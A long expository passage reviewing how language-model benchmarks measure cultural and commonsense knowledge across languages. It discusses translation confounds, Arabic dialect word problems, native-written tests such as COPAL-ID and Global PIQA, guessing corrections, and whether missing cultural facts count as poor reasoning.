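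A negative gap means the model does better in English. GlobalGap measures general proficiency in the local language compared with English. LocalGap measures that proficiency plus any advantage from asking about a culture in its own language. Subtracting GlobalGap from LocalGap should leave only that advantage. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. It is the interaction from the four-cell grid, measured in units of ability.

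The table gives the average gaps, with the languages grouped by how much text and data exist for them, from least to most.

| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

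In the first row, the calculation is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. For questions that a model answers correctly 75% of the time in English, its accuracy in Telugu or Nepali would fall to 47% if the questions were culture-agnostic, but only to 70% if they were about local culture. Models still did worse in these two languages than in English on questions about local culture, but the drop was much smaller than their general proficiency in the languages would predict.

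Across the models and languages in the main results, GlobalGap was never positive and KnowledgeGap was positive 98% of the time. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had some of the smallest disadvantages in the local languages. In most cases, they answered culture-specific questions better in the local language than in English, so the advantage was visible without correction.

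The Rasch model is useful here mainly for its scale, on which a drop from 88% to 73% is about the same size as one from 73% to 50%. Because each language model has a separate ability for each pool, we can't tell from the data whether low scores on the cultural pool come from hard questions or low ability. This doesn't affect the gaps between languages, because each gap compares two languages on the same questions.

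### Whether translation leaves a question equally hard

Giving each question one difficulty assumes that translation doesn't make it harder or easier. If translation makes a whole set of questions harder, the estimate of ability in that language will be too low. Because the two pools were translated in opposite directions, poor translation of either one increases KnowledgeGap. The culture-agnostic questions were written in English, so poor translation lowers the local score and makes GlobalGap more negative. The culture-specific questions were written in the local language, so poor translation lowers the English score and makes LocalGap more positive.

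Suppose a model loses t units of ability when it reads any translated question, its true disadvantage in the local language is p, and local culture makes no difference. Then GlobalGap is −p − t and LocalGap is −p + t. Subtracting GlobalGap from LocalGap gives a KnowledgeGap of 2t, even though there is no knowledge advantage.

Thellmann and colleagues linked translation errors to a loss of about 4.3 points, which is about 0.2 units at the accuracies they observed. Twice that, 0.4, is roughly half of a typical KnowledgeGap. The comparison is rough because they studied European languages and unchecked translations. *The Masked Advantage* used native speakers to grade the English version of every cultural question and kept only those with the top grade. Outright failures were rare before this filter, ranging from none in Telugu to 7% in Nepali. But the graders didn't check the translations of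 the culture-agnostic questions, and even an accurate translation can be less familiar to a model than the original.

Memorisation would have the same effect as poor translation. GlobalMMLU's questions come from a well-known English test, and the local exams have been online in their own languages. A model that has seen the questions in their original language will have an advantage in English on GlobalMMLU and in the local language on the local exams.

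Models from Chinese companies had an average KnowledgeGap of 1.44 in Chinese, compared with 0.74 for other models. Bad translations alone can't easily explain this difference, because all the models answered the same translations. The Chinese models may be able to draw on more knowledge about China in Chinese, or they may have seen more Chinese exam questions in training. Some of the local-language advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

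In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested the assumption of equal difficulty more directly. They gave the original MGSM to 102 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, fitted a separate Rasch model for each of its 11 languages, and compared the problems' difficulty rankings across languages. Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and near 0 if unrelated, was 0.544. The correlation between pairs of languages averaged 0.50, ranging from 0.19 for French and Telugu to 0.72 for German and Russian.

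Some problems kept almost the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved a long way. The standard deviation of a problem's rank across languages averaged 48.5 places out of 250, compared with about 72 for random ranks. Dhar and colleagues traced the instability to particular problems, using a test for differential item functioning that treats each language as a group of test-takers. MGSM's mistranslations could explain some of the movement. The models may also have solved so few problems in Telugu that the difficulty of those problems was hard to estimate.

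These results show that individual questions don't all stay equally difficult when translated, but they cast less doubt on an average over hundreds of questions. If translation makes some questions harder and others easier, the changes largely cancel, though this is less likely in a pool as small as the 73 Japanese questions or the 75 Polish ones. If translation makes nearly all questions harder, the effect won't cancel in a pool of any size. Dhar and colleagues' rankings can't reveal such an effect, because making every question equally harder leaves their order unchanged.

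The questions in Ying and colleagues' study and in *The Masked Advantage* also test knowledge more than reasoning. Naming a popular sports team doesn't take several steps, and the exam prompts didn't ask models to reason step by step. The two studies suggest that models recall facts about a culture more easily in its own language. Word problems are more suitable for testing whether models also reason better about familiar scenes in that language.

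### Arabic word problems with local content

Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026) introduced a test of this kind, called DAR-MGSM, in *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*. It contains the 250 problems of the corrected MGSM in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects (Egyptian, Emirati, Jordanian, Moroccan and Saudi). Textbooks across the Arab world are written in Modern Standard Arabic, but people speak the dialects, and teachers often use them to explain the textbooks.

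Professional translators first translated the problems, keeping the original names, places and currencies. A program then created a second, localised version by replacing these and changing the digits, and people checked the results. In one problem, Lloyd has an egg farm in Toulouse and sells eggs for dollars. In the Egyptian version, Metwally has a farm in Cairo and sells them for Egyptian pounds. The price stays at 5 per dozen, although 5 Egyptian pounds is worth only about ten US cents. The digits change from 252 to ٢٥٢, the form common in Egypt and the Gulf.

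Eleven models averaged 65.5% on the translated problems and 63.4% on the localised ones. Three small models built for Arabic (Atlas-Chat-2B, Nile-Chat-4B and Jais2-8B-Chat) each lost about 5 points, which accounted for much of the difference. GPT-5.4, with its extended reasoning switched off, scored 89.1% on the translated problems and 89.7% on the localised ones.

Scores fell most for models built for Arabic when the problems used Arabic names and places. If models reasoned better when content matched the language, scores should have risen, especially for these models. GPT-5.4 improved slightly in all five dialects, but by at most four problems in each, which is well within what chance could produce.

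The differences between varieties suggest that something other than culture affected the scores. Standard Arabic doesn't belong to one country, so its example keeps the dollars and Toulouse and changes only the name and the digits. Its average still fell 3.3 points, tied with Egyptian Arabic for the largest drop. The average for Moroccan Arabic, which uses the same digits as English, fell only 0.5 points, even though the names, places and currency all changed. The new digits therefore seem a likely cause of the larger drops.

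Abo Mokh and colleagues also tested each kind of replacement alone. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in points, from the translated version.

| Variety | All replacements | Names only | Currency only | Places only | Digits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | −3.3 | −2.5 | not replaced | not replaced | −0.8 |
| Egyptian | −3.3 | +0.8 | −2.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Saudi | −2.5 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
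| Jordanian | −1.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Emirati | −1.6 | −1.1 | −1.7 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| Moroccan | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

Changing the digits lowered scores in all five varieties where it was done, by about 1 point on average. This helps to explain why Moroccan, whose digits weren't changed, lost so little, but not why Standard Arabic lost so much. Changing the names caused most of the drop in Standard Arabic, and changing the currency caused most of the drop in Egyptian. The combined effect can also differ from the sum of the separate effects. In Emirati, changing names, currency and digits separately lowered scores by a total of 4.5 points, but changing everything at once lowered them by only 1.6.

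The loss from changing names in Standard Arabic is larger than the variation between runs. The currency-only and places-only versions are identical to the translated one, so they serve as reruns, and the average varied by only 0.2 points across the three. It is still odd that Arabic names should be harder than "Lloyd" in an Arabic sentence. A model might sometimes fail to recognise an Arabic name because Arabic has no capital letters and many names are also ordinary words, but the same should then happen in Egyptian, where new names slightly raised the average. Testing a second set of names would show whether Arabic names in general cause the loss or only the ones the program chose.

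For the three Gemma 4 models, Abo Mokh and colleagues also report which answers changed. New names made 159 answers wrong and 152 right, so they had almost no net effect. New digits made 103 wrong and 114 right. New currencies made 100 wrong and only 53 right, which lowered accuracy by 3 points on the problems involving money. This is more evidence that money is the hardest thing to localise, though unrealistic prices may have caused as much of the drop as unfamiliar currencies.

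Abo Mokh and colleagues conclude that localisation changes how models reason, even when the overall score hardly changes. Their evidence is mixed. When all the replacements were made, 8.8% of the Gemma models' answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. But when the models answered with some randomness, their answers to the same translated problem also changed between attempts. Localisation changed more answers than repeating the same problem did in 13 of 18 combinations of model and variety, and fewer in four.

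They also tried to repair the answers that had changed. While a model worked on one version of a problem, they overwrote its internal activity at the replaced words with its activity from the other version. In the best layer, this gave the right answer 54.7% of the time, compared with 35.7% when they overwrote the activity at unrelated words. The replaced words therefore seem to matter. However, activity from a completely different problem worked almost as well, at 52.3%, so the experiment doesn't show that the meaning of a particular name or currency caused the errors.

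DAR-MGSM also can't separate the effect of language from that of setting. Its two versions correspond to the right-hand column of the grid, with American and local content in Arabic. The left-hand column would need both in English. The original English problems exist, but Abo Mokh and colleagues report no scores for them, and nobody wrote an English version about Metwally's farm in Cairo. If models lost 2 points on that version too, the content or the rewriting would be responsible. If they lost nothing, the drop in Arabic would come from combining that content with the language. Azime and colleagues tested English problems with African names and currencies, but these weren't made in the same way as their African-language versions.

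Scores depended much more on the variety of Arabic than on localisation. On the translated problems, the models averaged 70.8% in Emirati and 55.3% in Moroccan, and even GPT-5.4 fell from 93.2% in Jordanian to 84.4% in Moroccan. Translation quality may contribute to these differences. In-house reviewers made major corrections to 49.6% of the Standard Arabic problems but only 4.0% of the Saudi ones. The Saudi translations may have been excellent, or the reviewers may have missed errors in them. GPT-5.4 scored 7.6 points lower in Saudi than in Jordanian, so it is worth checking for missed errors.

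### Changing the language of reasoning

Models often reason in English even when the question is in another language, so some researchers have tested combinations of question language and reasoning language instead of combinations of question language and cultural setting.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Matters*, kept the question the same and controlled the language of the reasoning trace. They wrote the start of each trace, such as "Okay" for English or "Primero" for Spanish, and the models usually continued in that language. The table shows the average accuracy of four open reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems that the team translated with Google Translate.

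| Question language | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7% | 85.9% |
| Spanish | 88.0% | 72.5% |
| Telugu | 70.0% | 46.2% |
| Swahili | 57.4% | 25.9% |

On Swahili questions, the models scored 31.5 points lower when they reasoned in Swahili than when they reasoned in English. The questions were the same in both cases, so bad translation can't explain the drop. The language of the question also mattered, since even with English reasoning, the models scored about 30 points lower on Swahili questions than on Chinese ones.

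The pattern was different on CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about many countries. Using the local language instead of English raised scores in some regions, by an average of 1.0 point in Southern Europe and 2.9 points in Oceania. Tam and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reasoning in the local language helps with cultural questions, but the gains are small and uneven. The gain in Oceania is also puzzling, since most people in Australia and New Zealand speak English.

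The language of the solutions a model learns from can also affect how well it performs. In *Isolating the Language Shell*, Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on about 7,200 GSM8K problems in Korean, Chinese or German. The worked solutions contained the same steps but were written in English, in the language of the question, or in English with key terms in that language. On medium-difficulty problems in Korean, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 35.2% after training on English solutions, 25.6% after Korean ones and 40.8% after English ones with Korean key terms.

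No choice was best in every case. Kwon and colleagues found a clear difference in only five comparisons, all involving Qwen, and in those, English or mixed solutions beat fully translated ones. Google's Gemma 3 4B showed no clear difference. The team did not adjust for the many comparisons it made, so one or two of the five could be due to chance.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, applied the same idea to moral dilemmas. They took 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly and adapted 1,048 more from a Chinese collection. Nine models judged every story in both English and Chinese, and for each version they were told to reason once in English and once in Chinese.

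On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language moved the share of people the models judged to be in the wrong by an average of 7.16 points, and changing the story's language moved it by 3.46. On the Chinese stories, the figures were 6.88 and 3.34. Yet both changes altered about the same number of individual verdicts, and for some models changing the story's language altered more. Verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out in the overall share, so reasoning language seems to have pushed verdicts more consistently in one direction.

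These verdicts have no answer key, so a change doesn't mean the model reasoned better or worse. Some models also ignored the instruction to reason in English. One prompt told the model to be a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, which may suggest a cultural point of view as well as a language. Li and colleagues tested this by asking models to reason in Chinese using English moral standards. The effect shrank but didn't disappear.

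## Commonsense tests written by native speakers

Localising an English question replaces its names and prices, but an English speaker still chose the topic. Several teams have therefore asked native speakers to write new questions based on local life. Others have had a language model write questions separately in each language, which is cheaper.

### Everyday life in Jakarta

Wibowo, Fuadi and colleagues (2023), in *COPAL-ID*, wrote 559 Indonesian items in COPA's format, because they found XCOPA's Indonesian part awkwardly phrased and Western in its scenes. The five writers had grown up in Indonesia and knew Jakarta well. Every item had to involve at least one of three kinds of local knowledge:

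- Local terminology means names and abbreviations that residents know. In one item, a man has updated his *KK*, and the test-taker must choose whether he has just married or just graduated. A *KK* is the legal document that lists the members of a household, so he has just married.
- Culture means customs. A child gets into a top university, and the family eats either *nasi kuning*, a yellow rice that people often serve at celebrations, or *nasi uduk*, a rice dish often eaten at breakfast.
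- Language means idioms and ambiguous words. After a burglary, a neighbour "can only bite his fingers", an expression for helplessness. The wrong option is that he literally bit his finger.

Two of the other writers then answered each item without seeing the intended answer, and noted anything ambiguous, obscure or too obvious. If either chose the wrong answer or raised a concern, all five writers discussed the item. People who had not worked on the test later answered about 95% of the items correctly.

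The table compares accuracy on XCOPA's Indonesian part with accuracy on COPAL-ID. The human accuracy for XCOPA comes from *BHASA* (2023), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages.

| | XCOPA, Indonesian | COPAL-ID | COPAL-ID, machine-translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | 79.4% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 76.2% | 66.9% | 56.5% |
| Sailor 7B | 76.8% | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| ChatGPT | 90.8% | 76.7% | not tested |
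| GPT-4 | 97.2% | 92.1% | not tested |
| People | 100% | 95.0% | not tested |

All the models did worse on COPAL-ID than on XCOPA's Indonesian test, but people did too. GPT-4 and people both dropped 5 points, so GPT-4's drop may only mean that COPAL-ID has more doubtful items. ChatGPT's drop of 14 points is too large for that explanation. The human comparison is rough, because the 100% human score on XCOPA matches the score of its Indonesian translator, who had also helped to settle the answer key.

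Translating the items into English lowered the open models' scores to not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Wibowo and colleagues suspect that the translation program mistranslated rare local terms. Even an accurate translation can spoil an item. In the one about the burgled neighbour, for example, both options become sentences about bitten fingers.

GPT-4 also had learned some things that it applied only when prompted. Telling it to reason as an Indonesian accustomed to Jakarta's culture raised its score from 83.0% to 86.6% with no worked examples in the prompt, and from 89.8% to the 92.1% in the table with them.

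Newer models have had mixed results. Aji and Cohn (2025), in *LoraxBench*, tested open and commercial models on 365 of the items. Most models, including recent versions of Qwen and Aya, still scored close to 50% in Indonesian, and only a handful did reasonably well. Scores fell further when professional translators put the items into local languages such as Balinese and Buginese.

Stronger models do much better on a related test. In *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the human baseline by more than 10% on Indonesian questions that combine cultural knowledge with several steps of reasoning. The questions differ from those in COPAL-ID, so the result doesn't show how these models would score on it, but the best models are probably not generally ignorant of Indonesian customs.

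### Questions that a language model writes

Writing by hand is slow. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *mCSQA*, adapted the method behind CommonsenseQA so that GPT-3.5 could do most of the work. They repeated the same steps separately in English, Japanese, Chinese, German, Portuguese, Dutch, French and Russian:

1. GPT-3.5 wrote questions from ConceptNet's entries in that language, improved the wording and added wrong options.
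2. It then tried to answer the questions. Those it got right entered the test as "easy".
3. Two crowd workers checked the rest. If both accepted a question, it entered the test as "hard".

The cost was about 0.2 cents per question, compared with 33 cents for CommonsenseQA.

Questions written by native speakers can use distinctions that translation would erase. An English question about how we make a cake has the options *roast*, *broil*, *grill*, *toast* and *bake*. Japanese uses the single verb *yaku* for all five. A Japanese question about elderly people has five words for "I" as options, including *washi*, *boku* and *ore*, and all five become "me" in English.

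The scores are difficult to compare between languages, however, because the tests contain different shares of "hard" questions, which GPT-3.5 had failed. These make up 21% of the English test and 46% of the Russian one. GPT-4 answered 81.0% of the English questions correctly and 48.9% of the Russian ones, while people scored 93% and 94% on small samples. Part of the gap between GPT-4's scores therefore comes from how the team selected the questions.

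Crowd workers also didn't check the questions most likely to contain the model's own assumptions. If GPT-3.5 wrote a Russian question around an American custom and then gave the American answer, the question counted as easy, so no crowd worker saw it.

To compare model-written questions with human ones, Putri and colleagues gave the same list of concepts to GPT-4 Turbo and to 12 people from Java and Bali, and asked for questions in Indonesian and Sundanese. They reviewed 300 of the model's questions in each language and found no errors in 69% of the Indonesian ones and 51% of the Sundanese ones. Most of the Indonesian errors were typing mistakes. The Sundanese questions often had awkward sentences, and about a third of their sets of answer options were partly in the wrong language.

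Adapting English questions had worked even worse for Sundanese. GPT-4 Turbo first adapted them into Indonesian, for example by replacing snow with volcanic ashfall, and Google's translation program then translated them into Sundanese. Only 15% of the resulting questions were free of errors.

The model's questions also contained less local detail. Given the concept *kerupuk* (crackers), people could write about a particular regional kind, while GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about what crackers are usually made of. Putri and colleagues point out that the human set contains 8,596 different words and the model's set 6,677. That is weaker evidence, because the human set has about a third more questions.

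Models generally scored higher on the questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote. This was true even of MistralOrca, which was trained mainly on English, so many of those questions probably required little local knowledge. The difference was smaller for the strongest models.

Answer options can make a model look better than it is, even on good human-written questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 90% on the human-written Indonesian questions, but 75% on 100 of them asked without options. Most of its wrong answers on those 100 were not specific enough to Indonesia.

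### How contributors wrote Global PIQA

*Global PIQA* covers far more languages. It first appeared in 2025, and the expanded 2026 version involved more than 350 contributors in over 65 countries. Most were volunteers who work on language technology and speak the language they contributed to, and they became co-authors.

The non-parallel part has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, with two options per question. Under the instructions, an average native speaker should know the answer, and the wrong option should resemble the right one without being absurd. Writers were also encouraged to include questions about local food, customs and folklore. Of the 146 groups, 128 drafted all their questions by hand. Another 16 started from drafts by language models and filtered them heavily, and one Indonesian group threw away 85% of its drafts.

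At least one native speaker wrote or checked every question. The organisers then read English machine translations of the questions and removed about 2,000 of the 31,000 because they were off the subject or trivially easy. They also found two sets in which many of the answer labels were reversed. When a language had more than 100 questions, they chose culturally specific ones first, which raised the share of such questions to 59.9%.

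Speakers of 126 of the varieties then checked the selected questions again and changed 7.3% of them. In Malayalam, they replaced 22 questions that made no sense. Those questions had passed the earlier checks, so one review by a native speaker may not be enough.

The parallel part consists of 103 questions, each with four options, in 131 language varieties. Two native English speakers wrote the questions about objects, time, space and counting, with as little local content as possible. Google's Gemini models translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. The corrections changed about 25 characters per question on average, but 274 in Ekpeye and 209 in Idoma, two Nigerian languages that Gemini evidently writes badly.

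Some questions had no workable translation. The organisers dropped six from every language. One was about whether sugar melts or dissolves, but at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. They dropped two more from Ekpeye alone because it has no words for north, south, east or west. The Urhobo translator reported that the language has only three colour terms (red, white and black), and adapted the English words for blue and yellow.

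Dropping such questions is fair to the languages that lack the distinction. But because the writers started from English, the parallel part can't test a distinction that Japanese makes and English doesn't, such as the choice among words for "I".

### Scores and the correction for guessing

Some closed models average above 90% on both parts. Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the comparison, averages 82.4% on the parallel part and 84.9% on the non-parallel part. On the parallel part, it scores 88.1% for European languages and 60.5% for Sub-Saharan African languages. The gaps between individual languages are larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scores 100% in English and 32% in Ekpeye.

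These figures can't be compared directly between the two parts. Random guessing would score 25% with four options and 50% with two. A correction for guessing rescales accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 100:

corrected score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

After the correction, Gemma 4 31B averages 76.5 on the parallel part and 69.8 on the non-parallel part. It therefore does worse on the native-written questions, although it had seemed slightly better on them before the correction.

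The same calculation for Lingala, a language of Central Africa, starts from the best accuracy that any model reached, 92% on the parallel part and 72% on the other:

parallel: 100 × (92 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 89

non-parallel: 100 × (72 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 44

The table gives the best accuracy for seven languages before and after the correction. The two scores for a language may come from different models.

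| Language | Parallel | Non-parallel | Parallel, corrected | Non-parallel, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 96% | 100 | 92 |
| Swahili | 98% | 90% | 97 | 80 |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | 93 | 52 |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 89 | 44 |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% | 55 | 78 |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | 47 | 92 |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% | 16 | 50 |

The correction assumes that a model either can identify the right answer or picks at random. A model that can rule out two of four options will score above chance, and one that tends to pick a plausible wrong option will score below it. The corrected scores therefore put the two formats on roughly the same scale, but they aren't an exact count of the questions a model could answer without guessing.

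### Why Lingala and Isoko differ

In Lingala, models do well on translated questions but poorly on those written by native speakers. *Global PIQA* attributes this to the models' cultural knowledge being weaker than their command of the language. This is plausible because one of the two groups that wrote Lingala questions focused on rural life, including preparing cassava, cooking termites and travelling by river.

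Cultural specificity probably does not explain all of the best model's 28 mistakes on the 100 Lingala questions. The organisers marked only 53 of the questions as culturally specific. If all the mistakes were on those 53, the model would have answered 25 of them correctly, which is no better than guessing. Some mistakes more likely have other causes, such as Lingala that is harder to read than translated text, or errors in the answer key.

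The best model scores only 70% on the 100 Sundanese questions written by native speakers. Just 6 of these questions are marked as culturally specific, so at least 24 of the model's 30 mistakes were on unmarked questions.

Testing models on English translations of the native questions could help separate these causes, as it did with word problems. Contributors have already corrected these translations for most of the languages, though only to convey the general meaning.

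Isoko, a language of Nigeria, has the opposite pattern. Models score very well on the native questions about Isoko customs but poorly on the simple parallel questions about objects and counting, probably because the native questions are easier. With two options, recognising a few words may be enough to see which one fits, while choosing among four similar options about space or time takes a fuller understanding of the sentence. A poor translation could also have lowered the parallel score.

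Urhobo and Idoma show the same pattern as Isoko. The same community of linguists wrote the native questions for all three, and its style of question may have been easy for models. But Ekpeye also follows the pattern, and someone else wrote its questions, so that community's style can't be the only reason. All four languages have very little text available for training. A tester could check whether the options reveal the answer by showing models only the options, as Acquaye and colleagues did with their Ghanaian and American answers.

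### How far to trust 100 questions

With about 100 questions per language, these differences are too large to be due to chance. Lingala's scores of 72% and 92% have standard errors of about 4.5 and 2.7 points. The correction increases these to 9 and 3.6, so the 45-point difference between the corrected scores has a standard error of about 10. Chance can't explain Isoko's difference either, and the evidence for it is equally strong.

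Smaller differences mean much less. On the native questions, the best score is 97% in Japanese and 94% in Mandarin written in simplified characters, a difference of three questions that could easily be due to chance. The best score among many models also tends to be partly luck.

High scores are also hard to interpret because people don't always agree with the answer key. Fifteen people answered native questions in 12 of the varieties without seeing the key, and they averaged 95.1%. People scored 95% on the Mandarin set in simplified characters and 93% on the one in traditional characters, so a model that scores 94% in Mandarin may have no weakness there. The checks were informal, and most came from groups that chose to run them, so the results may overstate the quality of the other sets.

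Different people wrote each language's questions, and standard errors don't account for this. One of the Estonian groups tried its questions on six models and dropped or rewrote those that all six answered correctly. The English questions are a cleaned-up selection from the original PIQA, which has been public since 2019, so models may have seen them in training. Culturally specific questions make up 3% of the Canadian French set and 100% of the Amharic set. A lower score in Estonian than in English would therefore be poor evidence that a model reasons less well in Estonian. A Rasch model can't correct for these differences unless the languages share questions.

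Not all the native questions were originally written in their own language. One group adapted questions from English and Hindi reasoning textbooks to Indian settings and translated them into 12 languages, and other contributors later translated some of these into three more. Reusing questions makes those languages easier to compare, but it loses some of the independence that native writing was supposed to provide.

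A native speaker also doesn't represent everyone who shares the language. One person wrote all the Ekpeye questions, and the two people who wrote the Albanian ones mostly live outside the main Albanian-speaking area. *Global PIQA* describes its cultural examples as snapshots from particular authors, not portraits of whole cultures. CommonsenseQA has the same problem, since ten people wrote most of its questions, but in *Global PIQA* one person may write all the questions used to score a language.

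Having more people check the questions can help. Putri and colleagues had five other annotators answer each human-written question, and dropped some that more than three found ambiguous. But people from the same place tend to approve the same local habits. COPAL-ID's five writers checked one another's work carefully, but Aji and Cohn still removed 194 of the 559 items before translating the rest, because they found the test too centred on Jakarta.

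## Whether missing background knowledge counts as poor reasoning

A model that doesn't know why American judges bang gavels may well get the COPA question about a gavel wrong. Whether that error counts as poor reasoning depends partly on the definition of reasoning.

On one view, reasoning is what someone does with premises, so a missing cultural fact is only a gap in knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues imply this when they define reasoning as drawing logical conclusions from available information. Mercier implies it too, having defended villagers' reasoning by noting that they did well once they accepted the premises.

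On the other view, common sense consists largely of such facts, so if a tester removed them all, nothing would remain to measure. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) partly agree. They treat commonsense knowledge as a fundamental part of human reasoning, which people rarely put into words because they assume that others share it. But they also separate general common sense, such as that lemons are sour, from cultural common sense, such as that wedding dresses are typically red, which is common sense in China, India and Vietnam but not in Italy or France. *Culture is Everywhere* implies a stronger version of the view, since a test can't be free of culture if language itself carries it.

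The choice affects what a tester can report. If knowledge can be separated from reasoning, the tester can score a model on each. Otherwise, the tester can report only how much common sense the model has for life in Kenya and how much it has for life in the United States.

### Stating the missing fact

A tester can often find out whether a missing fact caused a model's wrong answer to a particular question by adding the fact, for example that American judges bang a gavel to call for quiet, and asking again. If the model then answers correctly, it could already draw the inference but either lacked the fact or failed to recall it. If it still answers incorrectly, the error has another cause.

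The added sentence can also help when no knowledge is missing, because it indicates which fact is relevant. A control would add a true but useless sentence on the same subject, such as that American judges wear black robes. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of questions as written, 63% with the useless sentences and 85% with the needed facts. The facts then account for 22 points, and the 15% of questions the model still gets wrong need another explanation.

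*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar experiment without the control. It used GPT-4 to write 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, and models had to classify a character's behaviour as acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. In one story, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The story doesn't mention a country, but the prompt adds either the country (Egypt), the country and a general value (appreciation of the host's effort), or the rule itself (leave a little food to show that there was plenty).

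Given only the country, the three best models scored between 51% and 56%. Adding the value raised their scores to between 59% and 63%. With the rule, GPT-4 scored 87.6% and Mistral 7B 81.8%, compared with 95.6% for people. Providing the rule eliminated most of the errors, which supports the view that the models had lacked knowledge. GPT-4 may have had an advantage on stories it had written, but Mistral's score also rose by at least 25 points.

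Many of the remaining errors were on the neutral stories, where five of the better models averaged only 42% even when given the rule. In one such story, Alex shares lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, and the rule is about complimenting the food. The expected answer is "neutral" because the rule doesn't apply to what Alex did. A model that calls sharing lunch acceptable may have misunderstood the label rather than reasoned badly about manners.

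*CultureForest* (2026) repeats the experiment with newer models and harder questions. Each of its 5,378 scenarios depends on three norms from one country, and only one of the four options respects all three. The top models all scored above 90% at picking the best option. When models had to judge each option separately and get all four right, GPT-5.2 scored 53.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 52.2%.

The team tested what the models knew by asking about each norm and its opposite, and counted a norm as known only if the model accepted it and rejected its opposite. Models did better on scenarios where they knew at least two of the three norms. But among the top models, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate and knew the fewest norms. When the team put all three norms in the prompt, every model improved, but the ranking of the top models stayed the same and the gains levelled off as models grew larger. *CultureForest*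 concludes that models are now held back mainly by difficulty using cultural knowledge rather than by a lack of it.

That conclusion is plausible, but the scoring exaggerates the problem. A model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, will get all four right only 52% of the time (0.85⁴). The answer key also counts an option as inappropriate if it breaks any of the three norms, even one that the test classes as sometimes acceptable to break. A model may therefore lose the point even if it knows such a norm and applies it sensibly.

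### Knowing a fact and recalling it

A model can also describe a norm correctly when asked about it directly but fail to retrieve it when understanding a story depends on it. It isn't obvious whether this is a failure of knowledge or of reasoning.

*x1* (2026) shows that recalling background knowledge can be part of reasoning. Its models recalled cultural facts as explicit steps in their reasoning. Thinking in the language associated with a culture led them to recall fewer facts per answer, but a larger share of those facts was correct.

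Training a model on more text about a culture doesn't necessarily help it find the right premise. In *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026), every model did better on questions about Persian cultural facts than on scenarios that required using such facts. After further training on Persian text, one model accepted 91% of true statements about the culture, up from 63%, but rejected only 30% of false ones, down from 73%. The training seems to have made the model more likely to accept any statement that sounded Persian, whether or not it was true. Its score on the scenarios rose only from 53% to 54%.

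These results support separating knowledge from reasoning when the aim is to explain a particular error. They don't show that a test of common sense could be free of cultural assumptions. Adding the fact about gavels works only because the model already knows what a courtroom is and why a judge would want quiet. A tester can add a few missing premises, but not everything a question takes for granted.

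### Twelve examples from one country

A tester who doesn't know which fact is missing could instead show the model a few examples from the same region. Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*. They used ArabCulture, a set of about 3,200 human-written items on customs in 13 Arab countries, each with one right answer and two wrong ones. They used 12 examples from one country at a time and tested the model on other items from all 13 countries.

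They put the examples in the prompt and, separately, used them in DITTO, a short round of training that teaches a model to prefer the examples to its own answers. The four models were Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which are multilingual, and ALLaM 7B and SILMA 9B, which were built for Arabic.

The multilingual models gained a lot on multiple-choice questions. Qwen rose by nearly 18 points with either method, and Gemma by 23 points with DITTO. Almheiri and colleagues take this as evidence that cultural knowledge carries over from one Arab country to another. But they also tried examples from the United States and two Indonesian provinces, Aceh and Papua. The table gives percentage accuracy on the Arab multiple-choice questions.

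| Source of the 12 examples | Qwen, in prompt | Qwen, DITTO | ALLaM, in prompt | ALLaM, DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 51.7 | 51.7 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Arab countries, average | 69.3 | 69.2 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| Aceh | 69.1 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 72.6 |
| Papua | 71.1 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 71.9 |
| United States | 68.7 | 69.9 | 65.6 | 73.3 |

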